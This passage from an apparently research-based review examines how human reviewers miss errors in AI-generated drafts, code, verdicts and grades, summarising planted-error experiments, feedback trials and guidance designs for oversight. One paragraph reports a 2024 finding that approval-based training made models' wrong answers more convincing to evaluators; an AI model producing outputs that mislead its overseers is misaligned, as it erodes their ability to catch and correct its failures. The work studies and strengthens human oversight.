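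The rate at which people miss a first failure also varies greatly with the setting, so no single figure would apply to every workplace. About 74% of the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who had not seen the aid fail. The latter group had passed a skills test and opened more than 90% of the relevant readings, while Bahner's students had opened about 60%. The difference between the two experiments is larger than the effect of having met an earlier failure.

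A first failure is also rare by definition, so the low-prevalence effect would lead people to miss it even if surprise played no part. Reichenbach and colleagues' results weakly suggest that surprise matters more than rarity. If rarity were the main cause, 20 correct diagnoses in a row should have led to more errors than five. Among students with no earlier failure, three made the error after 20 correct diagnoses and six after five. Among those with an earlier failure, two made it after 20 and none after five. Having met a failure at all made a clearer difference than how long ago or how rarely it had happened, but there were only 11 errors in total.

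The timing of the failure causes a similar difficulty. Experimenters tend to put the failure at the end of the experiment, when people have seen the machine work for longest and are also most tired. Moving the failure earlier reduces both their experience of a working machine and their tiredness.

A chess task in the 2026 stress tests partly solves the problem of measuring how people respond to a new failure. For one group, the share of moves on which the advice is good drops from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. For another, it rises from 20% to 80% at the same point, so both groups are equally tired and both face a change. Everyone also chooses a move before seeing the advice. If these unaided choices got worse too, the researchers would know that something other than the advice was responsible. The task continues for ten trials after the change, so they can track how quickly people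 adapt instead of recording a single hit or miss per person. However, the task measures how people respond to more frequent bad advice, which need not be bad in a new way. To test for novelty, the adviser would have to start failing in a respect that had never mattered before, such as by recommending sound moves throughout the opening and then misjudging every endgame.

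## Planted-error experiments on text, code and decisions produced by AI

Researchers can count the failures that reviewers miss only if they know which outputs are failures, so they usually plant errors in the outputs that people check. These experiments come close to the real task, because participants read a drafted message, a piece of code or a verdict and decide whether to accept it. But few of them control how novel the errors are, and participants would probably have recognised most of the errors below at once if somebody had pointed them out. The miss rates therefore mostly measure how often people overlook failures that are hard to see or that they never looked for, and any further effect of novelty has to be inferred.

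### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, with errors planted in some of the drafts. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated checks of clinical notes that also collects earlier figures for human reviewers. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* likewise reports an average miss rate of two-thirds.

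According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. If 13 to 15 people are about two-thirds of the sample, only about 20 physicians took part, so the rates are rough. The figures imply that in about a quarter of cases a physician edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful reading would count those cases as successes. 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

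The planted errors were either wrong statements or omissions. Physicians have met wrong and missing medical information throughout their careers, so these kinds of error were probably familiar, just hard to notice. But the physicians can't have had a good list of what to look for, since Biro and colleagues called for research into which errors language models are likely to make. If physicians miss two-thirds of errors in their own subject, they seem unlikely to do better at noticing an invented appointment.

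The human reviewers in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as wrong statements, which is surprising given how hard omissions are to notice. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI judge on pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a flawed version of it. The judges scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Biro and colleagues' result suggests that human reviewers don't share this weakness, although their detection rate was low for both kinds of error.

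Fox and colleagues also cite human results from Bedi and colleagues (2026), Shen and colleagues (2026) and MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors that physicians labelled.

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians check AI-drafted replies | Caught about 25–33% of errors |
| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians look for omissions with the source document beside them | Found 50.4% |
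| Shen and colleagues | Twelve radiologists look for missing words | Found 42–92%, average 61.8% |
| MEDEC | Two physicians say whether a text contains an error | Right on 81% and 69% of texts |

The results aren't directly comparable. The MEDEC figures include verdicts on error-free texts, so they are not detection rates. The radiologists could detect a missing word from the sentence around it, but a doctor can't tell from a fluent note that it leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned. None of these figures separates familiar types of error from types the reader had never seen.

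Planting an omission is difficult, and this affects what such experiments measure. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 55 attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The omissions that pass are the ones that can be made cleanly. Fox and colleagues know of no published figure for how often people catch an omission when the fact is missing from its proper place but still mentioned elsewhere.

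### A coding agent with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes program files itself, to complete six short Python tasks for an imaginary gym, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it produced a visible failure, where the code failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. For the third, it produced a silent defect, where the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

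Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could hand in a task, and the experimenters told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. The experimenters varied the order of the three conditions between participants and repeated each person's order in the second round. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

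They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges two classes when one ends just as the next begins | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops members from the list of any second class they attend | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first log entry instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
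| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first instead of the one made earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

These defects were hard to see but not very novel. The one people missed most often, in Conflicts, comes from writing "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than". Programmers make this mistake so often that introductory courses warn about it. Most participants had probably heard of it, yet 11 of 12 failed to fix it, so familiarity with a type of failure evidently doesn't guarantee detection. Results also varied widely between tasks, so the overall 39% depends as much on which six defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them.

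Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share resolved.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), and the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. One participant said they had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round, but after learning that one had failed, they suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly. Learning about one silent defect may have helped people find a different one, whereas in the Berlin experiments, experience of missed alarms did not make people check diagnoses more carefully.

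The improvement may have other causes. Participants had also practised for three tasks, and all the silent defects were variations on a neglected requirement. Two were nearly the same, so anyone who learned in the Equipment task that the agent had used the order of the log instead of the timestamps would have known roughly what to look for in Waitlist. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for correct code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from participants getting better at telling defective code from correct code, and how much from their being readier to report a defect.

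### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did on each silent-defect task, using their messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits. The 43 unresolved defects ended as follows:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but one that the defect did not affect | 5 |
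| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the four tasks in the last row, the reviewer did detect the failure. Counting them raises the detection rate from 39% to 45% (32 of 71).

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the misses came from doing only what was required. The most common problem was that the extra check could not have exposed the defect. In Billing, for example, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to handle the edge cases or write the tests, which can work, but only if the participant understands what the tests leave out. One participant who found the Tags defect had noticed that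 the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case.

The improvement in the second round came with better-targeted checks and better reading of the results, not more frequent checking. The share of tasks in which people checked a specific, relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, while the share in which they went beyond the required checks was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second. When they had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The five cases where people had the evidence but didn't recognise the defect resemble the "looking but not seeing" that Reichenbach and colleagues found with the spacecraft aid.

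Most of these reviews failed at the choice of what to test, which is also where novelty would probably do the most harm. Each defect in this experiment broke a written requirement, so people could have checked the requirements one at a time, but the doctor has no list of requirements that rules out invented appointments.

Cameras, sensors and activity logs were of little use for telling good checking from bad. Eye movements, heart measures and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish resolved from unresolved defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time went on fixing the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), which could mean they were reading carefully before they found it or thinking about a repair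 afterwards.

### Does a recent failure make people more alert?

Contrary to their expectation, Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall sign that a visible failure made people check the next output more closely. Participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is crude because everyone had already encountered a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

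When Dissanayake and colleagues divided the later defects by how recent the failure was, they found that people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046 in a test that compared participants) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty. They still call the evidence suggestive, because the 11 tasks came from only six people. They suggest that a failure revives scrutiny briefly and that a single success may be enough to end it. Activation decay in the memory models would predict a difference in this direction.

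The published totals give further reason for doubt. The two groups add up to 13 resolved defects out of 35, whereas 40% would be 14, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The groups also faced different tasks. The totals fit a design in which each set of tasks always came in the same order, with Equipment and Waitlist last in their sets. If that is right, the results for each sequence can be worked out, give or take one defect:

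| Tasks with the silent defect | What came before it in the round | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, Waitlist | A correct task, then a visible failure | 8 of 12 |
| Equipment, Waitlist | A visible failure, then a correct task | 1 of 11 |
| Billing, Attendance | A visible failure | 4 of 12 |
| Billing, Attendance | A correct task | 8 of 12 |
| Conflicts, Tags | Nothing | 7 of 24 |

For Equipment and Waitlist, the recency effect looks even stronger than in the published comparison, since both groups had the same tasks. But for Billing and Attendance, people did worse straight after a visible failure than after a correct task. If a recent failure generally made people check more carefully, it should have helped there too. With groups of six people, a few unusually careful or careless programmers could have produced either pattern.

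The visible failures were also crude. In most of them the code returned nothing or an empty list, unlike a subtle mistake about refunds. Seeing one wouldn't prompt a reviewer to test refunds, so any benefit would have to come from general alertness. A larger experiment would need to set the gap between the visible failure and the defect independently of the task, and to use gaps of more than one output.

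### Confidence after a missed failure

Participants in the coding experiment rated their confidence that each finished solution met all the requirements. They gave 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). Average confidence was 4.12 for unresolved defects and 4.30 for resolved ones in the first round, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants' confidence a noticeably better guide to whether they had resolved a defect. Confidence did not follow task difficulty either, averaging 4.08 for Conflicts, where one person in 12 succeeded.

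Some of this is unavoidable, because a person who hasn't noticed a defect has no reason to feel unsure about it, and a person who has just repaired one also believes that her code now works. An organisation that rechecked only the outputs its reviewers marked as unsure would therefore leave most of the missed failures unchecked. Rechecking only solutions with a rating of 3 or lower would have covered just nine of the 43.

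People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Among the 16 people who resolved only one of the two silent defects, the difference was 0.93 points. People used the scale differently, so a reviewer's rating was informative mainly when compared with her own usual rating. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing, and someone who has just found a bug will naturally feel that she checked well.

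Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy in a different task. An assertion is a line in a program that states what should be true at that point, such as that a balance is never negative. Eighty-six Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. They were right about 74% of the correct ones and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. A detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of only about 0.6. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. The programmers knew they had to judge correctness, so the task did not depend on their suspecting a problem. Their difficulty was working out whether a particular statement was true, so this is evidence about failures that are hard to see.

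Reviewers can be overconfident in their own judgment as well as in the AI. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI appeared confident. A reviewer could therefore skim a draft because it sounds confident, then trust her own impression from the skim. This wasn't a planted-error experiment, so it doesn't give a miss rate for novel failures or any others.

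In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after training that rewarded answers people approved of. The training made the models' wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the models similarly better at the tasks. Those models are now long out of date. Kaufman and Murali studied newer tools, but their result doesn't test the same claim because it includes no comparison before and after training. The mechanism still matters for novel failures because, if evaluators catch familiar errors and reward the rest, training will tend to remove the errors they know and leave those they don't notice. The evaluators in the 2024 study had to judge whether answers were correct, so again the errors were hard to see, but nothing established that they were of a new type.

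### Judging before or after seeing the AI's verdict

Reviewers usually see an AI system's recommendation before they have formed their own view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested how this order affects their judgment. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with witness testimony that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicting it in the third. One group saw the AI's rating first and then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen, while the other group judged first. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's rating.

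| Response to the case the AI got wrong | Saw the AI's rating first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 37% | 66% |
| Corrected the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |
| Changed the AI's rating to "medium" | 46% | 43% |
| Left the AI's rating as it was | 20% | 14% |

People who judged first were much more accurate, but most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the wrong rating. The remaining difference (43% versus 34%) was not statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues conclude that asking people to commit to a judgment first is probably wise but doesn't protect the final decision.

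The experiment's detection rate also depends heavily on what counts as detection. Only 25 of the 150 participants left the wrong rating in place, so 83% caught the failure if any change to the rating counts. But 67 chose "medium", which the testimony didn't support either, and only 58 (39%) reached the right answer. Many participants seem to have noticed a conflict and compromised. A doctor who isn't sure about the line on Thursday might similarly change "I have moved your appointment" to "Your appointment should now be on Thursday".

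A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases and dropped the more ambiguous testimony. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Participants rated each defendant's guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence, the average was 28.2 among people who had seen a wrong AI rating and 18.1 among those who judged before seeing it. When the testimony pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Correct ratings made no reliable difference. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance among 111 novice medical students, whose diagnoses became less accurate with misleading AI explanations but no more accurate with correct ones.

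In the first of these courtroom experiments, the error was new in that it was the first failure participants saw. The AI had been right in both earlier cases, and nobody had told them how accurate it was. The error wasn't subtle, because participants had just read seven testimonies pointing the other way. Few people would have found this type of error novel, since a wrong verdict is the most obvious way for such a system to fail. For Teng and colleagues' students, novelty and difficulty are hard to separate, because a beginner who accepts a plausible but false explanation may never have met that mistake and may also lack the knowledge to check it.

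### An error in plain view

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made the error very easy to find. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. They told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the other half that an AI system had. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grades.

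| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed grade too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Proposed grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed grade was harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair grade. The paper's estimate of the difference is 22% after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics and location. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the proposed grade was lenient, whether teachers thought it came from an AI made no reliable difference.

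A teacher who left the proposed grade alone would have been three points out, so on average teachers left about half of the harsh error in place, whoever had made it, and roughly 60% of the lenient one. The proposed grade influenced teachers much more than the AI label did. Some teachers may have noticed the error and still thought 2 out of 10 too cruel. The averages also don't show how many teachers left the 5 untouched, so they can't be turned into a detection rate.

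In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The paper's statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability. But in the same data, teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They gave those ratings after grading, so the ratings may reflect the decision rather than explain it. *AI blind spot* also stresses that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the AI. The paper is more cautious about these differences because some of the group estimates overlap.

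The planted error was familiar and easy to see, since any teacher could add up the marks. The experiment isolates reluctance to overrule a grade that someone or something else has already given. With a novel failure, a reviewer would feel the same reluctance but have much weaker grounds for overruling the output, because she would have no answer key to check it against.

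## Trials of feedback, training and guidance for reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers miss failures can give them feedback on their verdicts, write guidance on what to look for, or add an AI tool that explains or criticises each output. If the detection rate then rises, the reviewers may have become better at telling failures from sound outputs, or they may be flagging more outputs of both kinds. For novel failures, it also matters whether the gain extends to types that the feedback or guidance did not cover. In the experiments on explanations and AI critics below, people checked answers, predictions, recommendations or code from AI systems. The experiment on feedback used images of blood cells, so applying its results to reviewers of AI outputs is an inference.

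### Feedback with more failures in it

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. They received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers, and the prizes depended on their labels for these images. They received no feedback on the other two-thirds, 20% of which showed blasts.

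Blasts also made up 20% of the feedback images in two of the four groups, and 50% in the other two. One group in each pair answered yes or no, and the other gave a probability using a slider.

When blasts made up 20% of the images with feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts among the images without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer together. Epping and colleagues show the 50% rates only in a chart and report no d′. But a lower criterion would produce this pattern, and nothing in their account suggests that people also got better at recognising blasts.

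The feedback changed how people judged images even though blasts had not become more common in those images, much as Becker and colleagues' probes changed how people judged letters. A clinic could copy this by giving its doctors feedback on a set of drafts, half of which contain wrong doses. The blood-cell experiment had only one type of target, so it can't show whether the doctors would also query more of the invented appointments they see. The probe trials suggest that they would not.

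Epping and colleagues advise organisations to keep two sets of items with known answers. The first is used to give reviewers feedback and can contain as many failures as the organisation likes. The second is used to measure performance and should contain failures about as often as real work does. If a clinic measured its doctors on drafts with extra failures, it would overestimate their detection rate in ordinary work.

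### Asking for probabilities and combining them

Asking individuals for a probability instead of a yes or no made little difference to how many blasts they missed when feedback contained 20% blasts. It helped once Epping and colleagues combined the judgments of nine people. The average of nine probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the share of nine "yes" votes did. They then tried to correct the probabilities with a formula:

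ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. The values of α and β come from the feedback images, whose answers are known. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.67, a stated probability of 36% becomes 75%. Epping and colleagues recalibrated each person's answers this way, and in some cases then recalibrated the group's average too.

| Labels (20% blasts in the feedback) | Blasts missed | False alarms |
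|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated one by one | about 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated one by one and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made them miss more blasts. Epping and colleagues suggest that the method overcorrects when blasts are rare and is unstable when each person has seen few images with known answers. A simpler explanation may be that accurate probabilities for a rare event seldom exceed 50%, so a 50% cut-off misses many cases. The individuals' error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. If someone with that sensitivity gave perfectly accurate probabilities for cells of which 20% are blasts, and answered "blast" only above 50%, she would miss about 57% of blasts and raise false alarms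 on about 5% of the other cells, which is close to what happened. The cut-off therefore has to be lower if misses matter more than false alarms.

Group averages, by contrast, were too low. Among cells with an average between 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were blasts. This makes sense because several people who independently form a mild suspicion provide stronger evidence together than any one of them does alone. Recalibrating the average corrected this and cut misses from about 55% to 9%.

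That correction only moves the cut-off, since the formula doesn't change how the cells are ranked. The gain in sensitivity comes from averaging nine people's judgments. A miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3% give a d′ of about 3.2, twice that of an individual. If the nine had made unrelated errors, averaging would have roughly tripled d′, so they evidently shared some mistakes.

Recalibration also depends on known answers. A clinic could learn how far its doctors underrate wrong doses by checking their stated probabilities against drafts with known errors, but it has no such drafts for a failure that nobody has described. The probabilities may still be useful without recalibration. A doctor who finds the line about Thursday slightly odd would pass the draft if she had to answer yes or no, but she might give it a 15% chance of containing an error instead of her usual 2%, and somebody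 could look into why.

AI systems trained on reviewers' labels can also repeat the reviewers' misses. When Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on the labels, the models trained on the nine-person yes/no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels. A company that trains an AI on its reviewers' verdicts may therefore get a system that misses many of the same failures.

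### When a majority vote adds misses

Organisations often have several people label the same item and take the majority view. Epping and colleagues reanalysed laboratory data in which students classified the same kind of cells after being told how common blasts would be. When 10% of cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further.

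Voting amplifies whatever most people do. If each person has a probability p of being right about a blast, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If students judge independently and each has probability p of catching a blast, a majority vote is more likely than a single student to catch it when p is above 0.5 and less likely when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.489, a single student misses 51.1% of blasts, a majority of three misses 51.6%, and a majority of seven misses about 52.4%. The differences are small because p is so close to 0.5. In the same data, voting reduced misses when 25% of the cells were blasts, because most students then caught most of them.

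Reviewers are likely to catch far fewer than half of novel failures. The doctor in the worked example caught 20% of them and raised false alarms on 5% of sound drafts. If seven such doctors read every draft independently, a majority would catch only about 3% of novel failures, because a novel failure is most likely to draw a single objection, which a majority vote discards. If a single flag were enough to hold a draft back, they would catch 79%, but they would also hold back 30% of sound drafts.

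### Lists, examples, checklists and rubrics

Written guidance changes what reviewers look for, and some kinds prompt them to look further beyond known failures than others do. The table shows how each kind might affect review in the clinic.

| Guidance | What it describes | Example | Use against an invented appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error list | Types of failure found so far | "Drafts sometimes give the wrong dose" | None until someone reports one |
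| Worked example | One past failure, explained | A draft that falsely said a prescription had been sent | Some, if the doctor sees the likeness |
| Checklist | Steps to take on every output | "Compare every reported action with the record" | High, if a step covers reported actions |
| Rubric | Qualities to score | "Accuracy, 1 to 5" | Covers it, but gives no way to find it |

An error list makes novel types of failure familiar to the doctor, but only the types it includes. It should raise her sensitivity to those types, because she now knows that they make a draft wrong. It could also draw her attention away from errors that aren't on the list.

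A worked example also helps reviewers detect failures somewhat like it. In the earlier illustration of the generalized context model, a failure that resembled sound outputs had a 4% chance of being flagged. By the same formula, adding an example at distance 1.5 from that failure would raise the chance to about 20%, and a near copy would raise it to almost 50%. The explanation given with the example also matters, because a doctor told that "the model can't send prescriptions" may work out that it can't move appointments either.

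A checklist covers only the failures its rules describe. It suits work like that in the coding-agent experiment, where most misses came from running the wrong checks. Rubrics cover the widest range of failures but give reviewers the least guidance on what to look for. A doctor scoring "accuracy", for example, has to search broadly, which is the kind of search people did worst at in the visual-search experiments.

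These comparisons are based on reasoning, not trial results. None of the trials described here compared the four forms or scored reviewers separately on failures that the guidance omitted, though others may have. Separate scores are essential because the overall detection rate can make guidance look successful even when reviewers get worse at detecting the failures it omits. Suppose 90 of 100 failures are of listed types, and a new list raises the detection rate for them from 50% to 80% while lowering it for the other ten from 30% to 20%. The overall rate still rises from 48% to 74%.

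Tests of automatic checks give some idea of how much a short list of criteria can leave out. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks on a language model's outputs. For one medical task, the criteria were a word limit, six required fields and no personal information. The checks caught 9 of 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. The other 18 bad outputs had problems that the criteria didn't cover or that the checks failed to recognise. For a task about product descriptions, a different set of checks caught 73% of bad outputs but failed 39% of good ones. The two sets were about equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones (d′ of 0.8 and 0.9), so the second set's higher detection rate came almost entirely from failing more outputs, good and bad alike.

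### Criteria that change during review

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine people with experience of building language-model products use EvalGen. GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, had to name and describe up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet. The participants had up to 40 minutes to settle on a set of checks for 100 of its outputs, and they thought aloud as they worked.

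Five of the nine participants recognised new types of bad output that their criteria didn't cover, and wanted to add criteria for them. In most cases, the tool had already suggested a list of criteria. One participant had considered grading outputs first the option that needed the least thinking, but found that it revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another said that everyone should have to read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this change in people's standards "criteria drift". They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

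The same five people also reinterpreted criteria they already had, and this drift could hide failures. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or grown used to the model's mistakes. A doctor who reads enough drafts that fail to ask a follow-up question could similarly come to accept a reply without one.

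The study gives no detection rate, because nobody knew how many new types of failure the outputs contained or how many the participants read without noticing. With nine participants and one simple task, it mainly shows that reviewers can discover failures their guidance omits. EvalGen did not let people add a criterion while grading, and several realised they needed to go back and change earlier grades. This suggests that a doctor who notices an invented appointment in her fortieth draft should be able to add that failure to the guidance at once and search for it in the 39 drafts she has already passed.

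### Confirming what the AI said

Reviewers who know that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple aids in this situation. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read arguments for both options that a language model had written.

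People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answer. The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

The results also imply a detection rate of 37.5%, since the model was wrong about one question per person (192 in all) and participants reached the right answer to 72 of these. This rate overstates detection, because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation in 20 of the 72 cases, and 12 others involved such things as slips, outside help or no useful information at all. In the remaining 40 cases (21% of the 192), people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several replies. Given their overall accuracy, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which, combined with the 37.5%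 detection rate, gives a d′ of only about 0.6.

In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. It is hard to tell whether their sensitivity had improved. They moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the planned test found no significant evidence that this depended on whether the model was right, which suggests a lower criterion for rejecting its answers. But a lower criterion alone should also have made them reject more right answers, which Recchia and colleagues did not find. The arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate, because they had become less sure of a model that was usually right.

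Arguments for and against an output could help reviewers detect novel failures, because nobody has to name the failure in advance. A model asked to argue that the draft to the dizzy patient is wrong might point out that it has no access to the appointment book. But people may not use these arguments. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that presents evidence for and against each option without recommending any. The system did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged little with the evidence.

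Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written for that particular answer.

The checklists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. The two groups also did equally well on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts thought that each list for a wrong answer contained at least one point likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, but they judged only about 40% of all the points useful. Participants may have spent their 20 minutes on the rest. Among the first 67 participants, those with checklists did slightly worse than those without. This difference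 disappeared among the last 39, who earned $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the answer's claims, including claims that were irrelevant to the final choice. Similarly, a doctor reviewing the draft to the dizzy patient could trust the sentence about Thursday more because she had confirmed the drug's name, dose and common side effects.

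Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the others. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but the possibility is worth testing with a larger group.

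In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts from that experiment in the shorter conference version of their paper. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can raise overall accuracy, but it catches only errors that the reviewer could have recognised without help, so it does not help her detect a novel failure that looks ordinary to her. Recchia and colleagues also stress that their results concern only simple protocols and provide little evidence about more elaborate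 ones, such as debates over several rounds.

### Explanations that persuade

Many AI systems give reasons for their recommendations, partly so that people can spot bad ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these reasons help. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

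Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality over recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria, which suggests that they took coherence as a sign of correctness.

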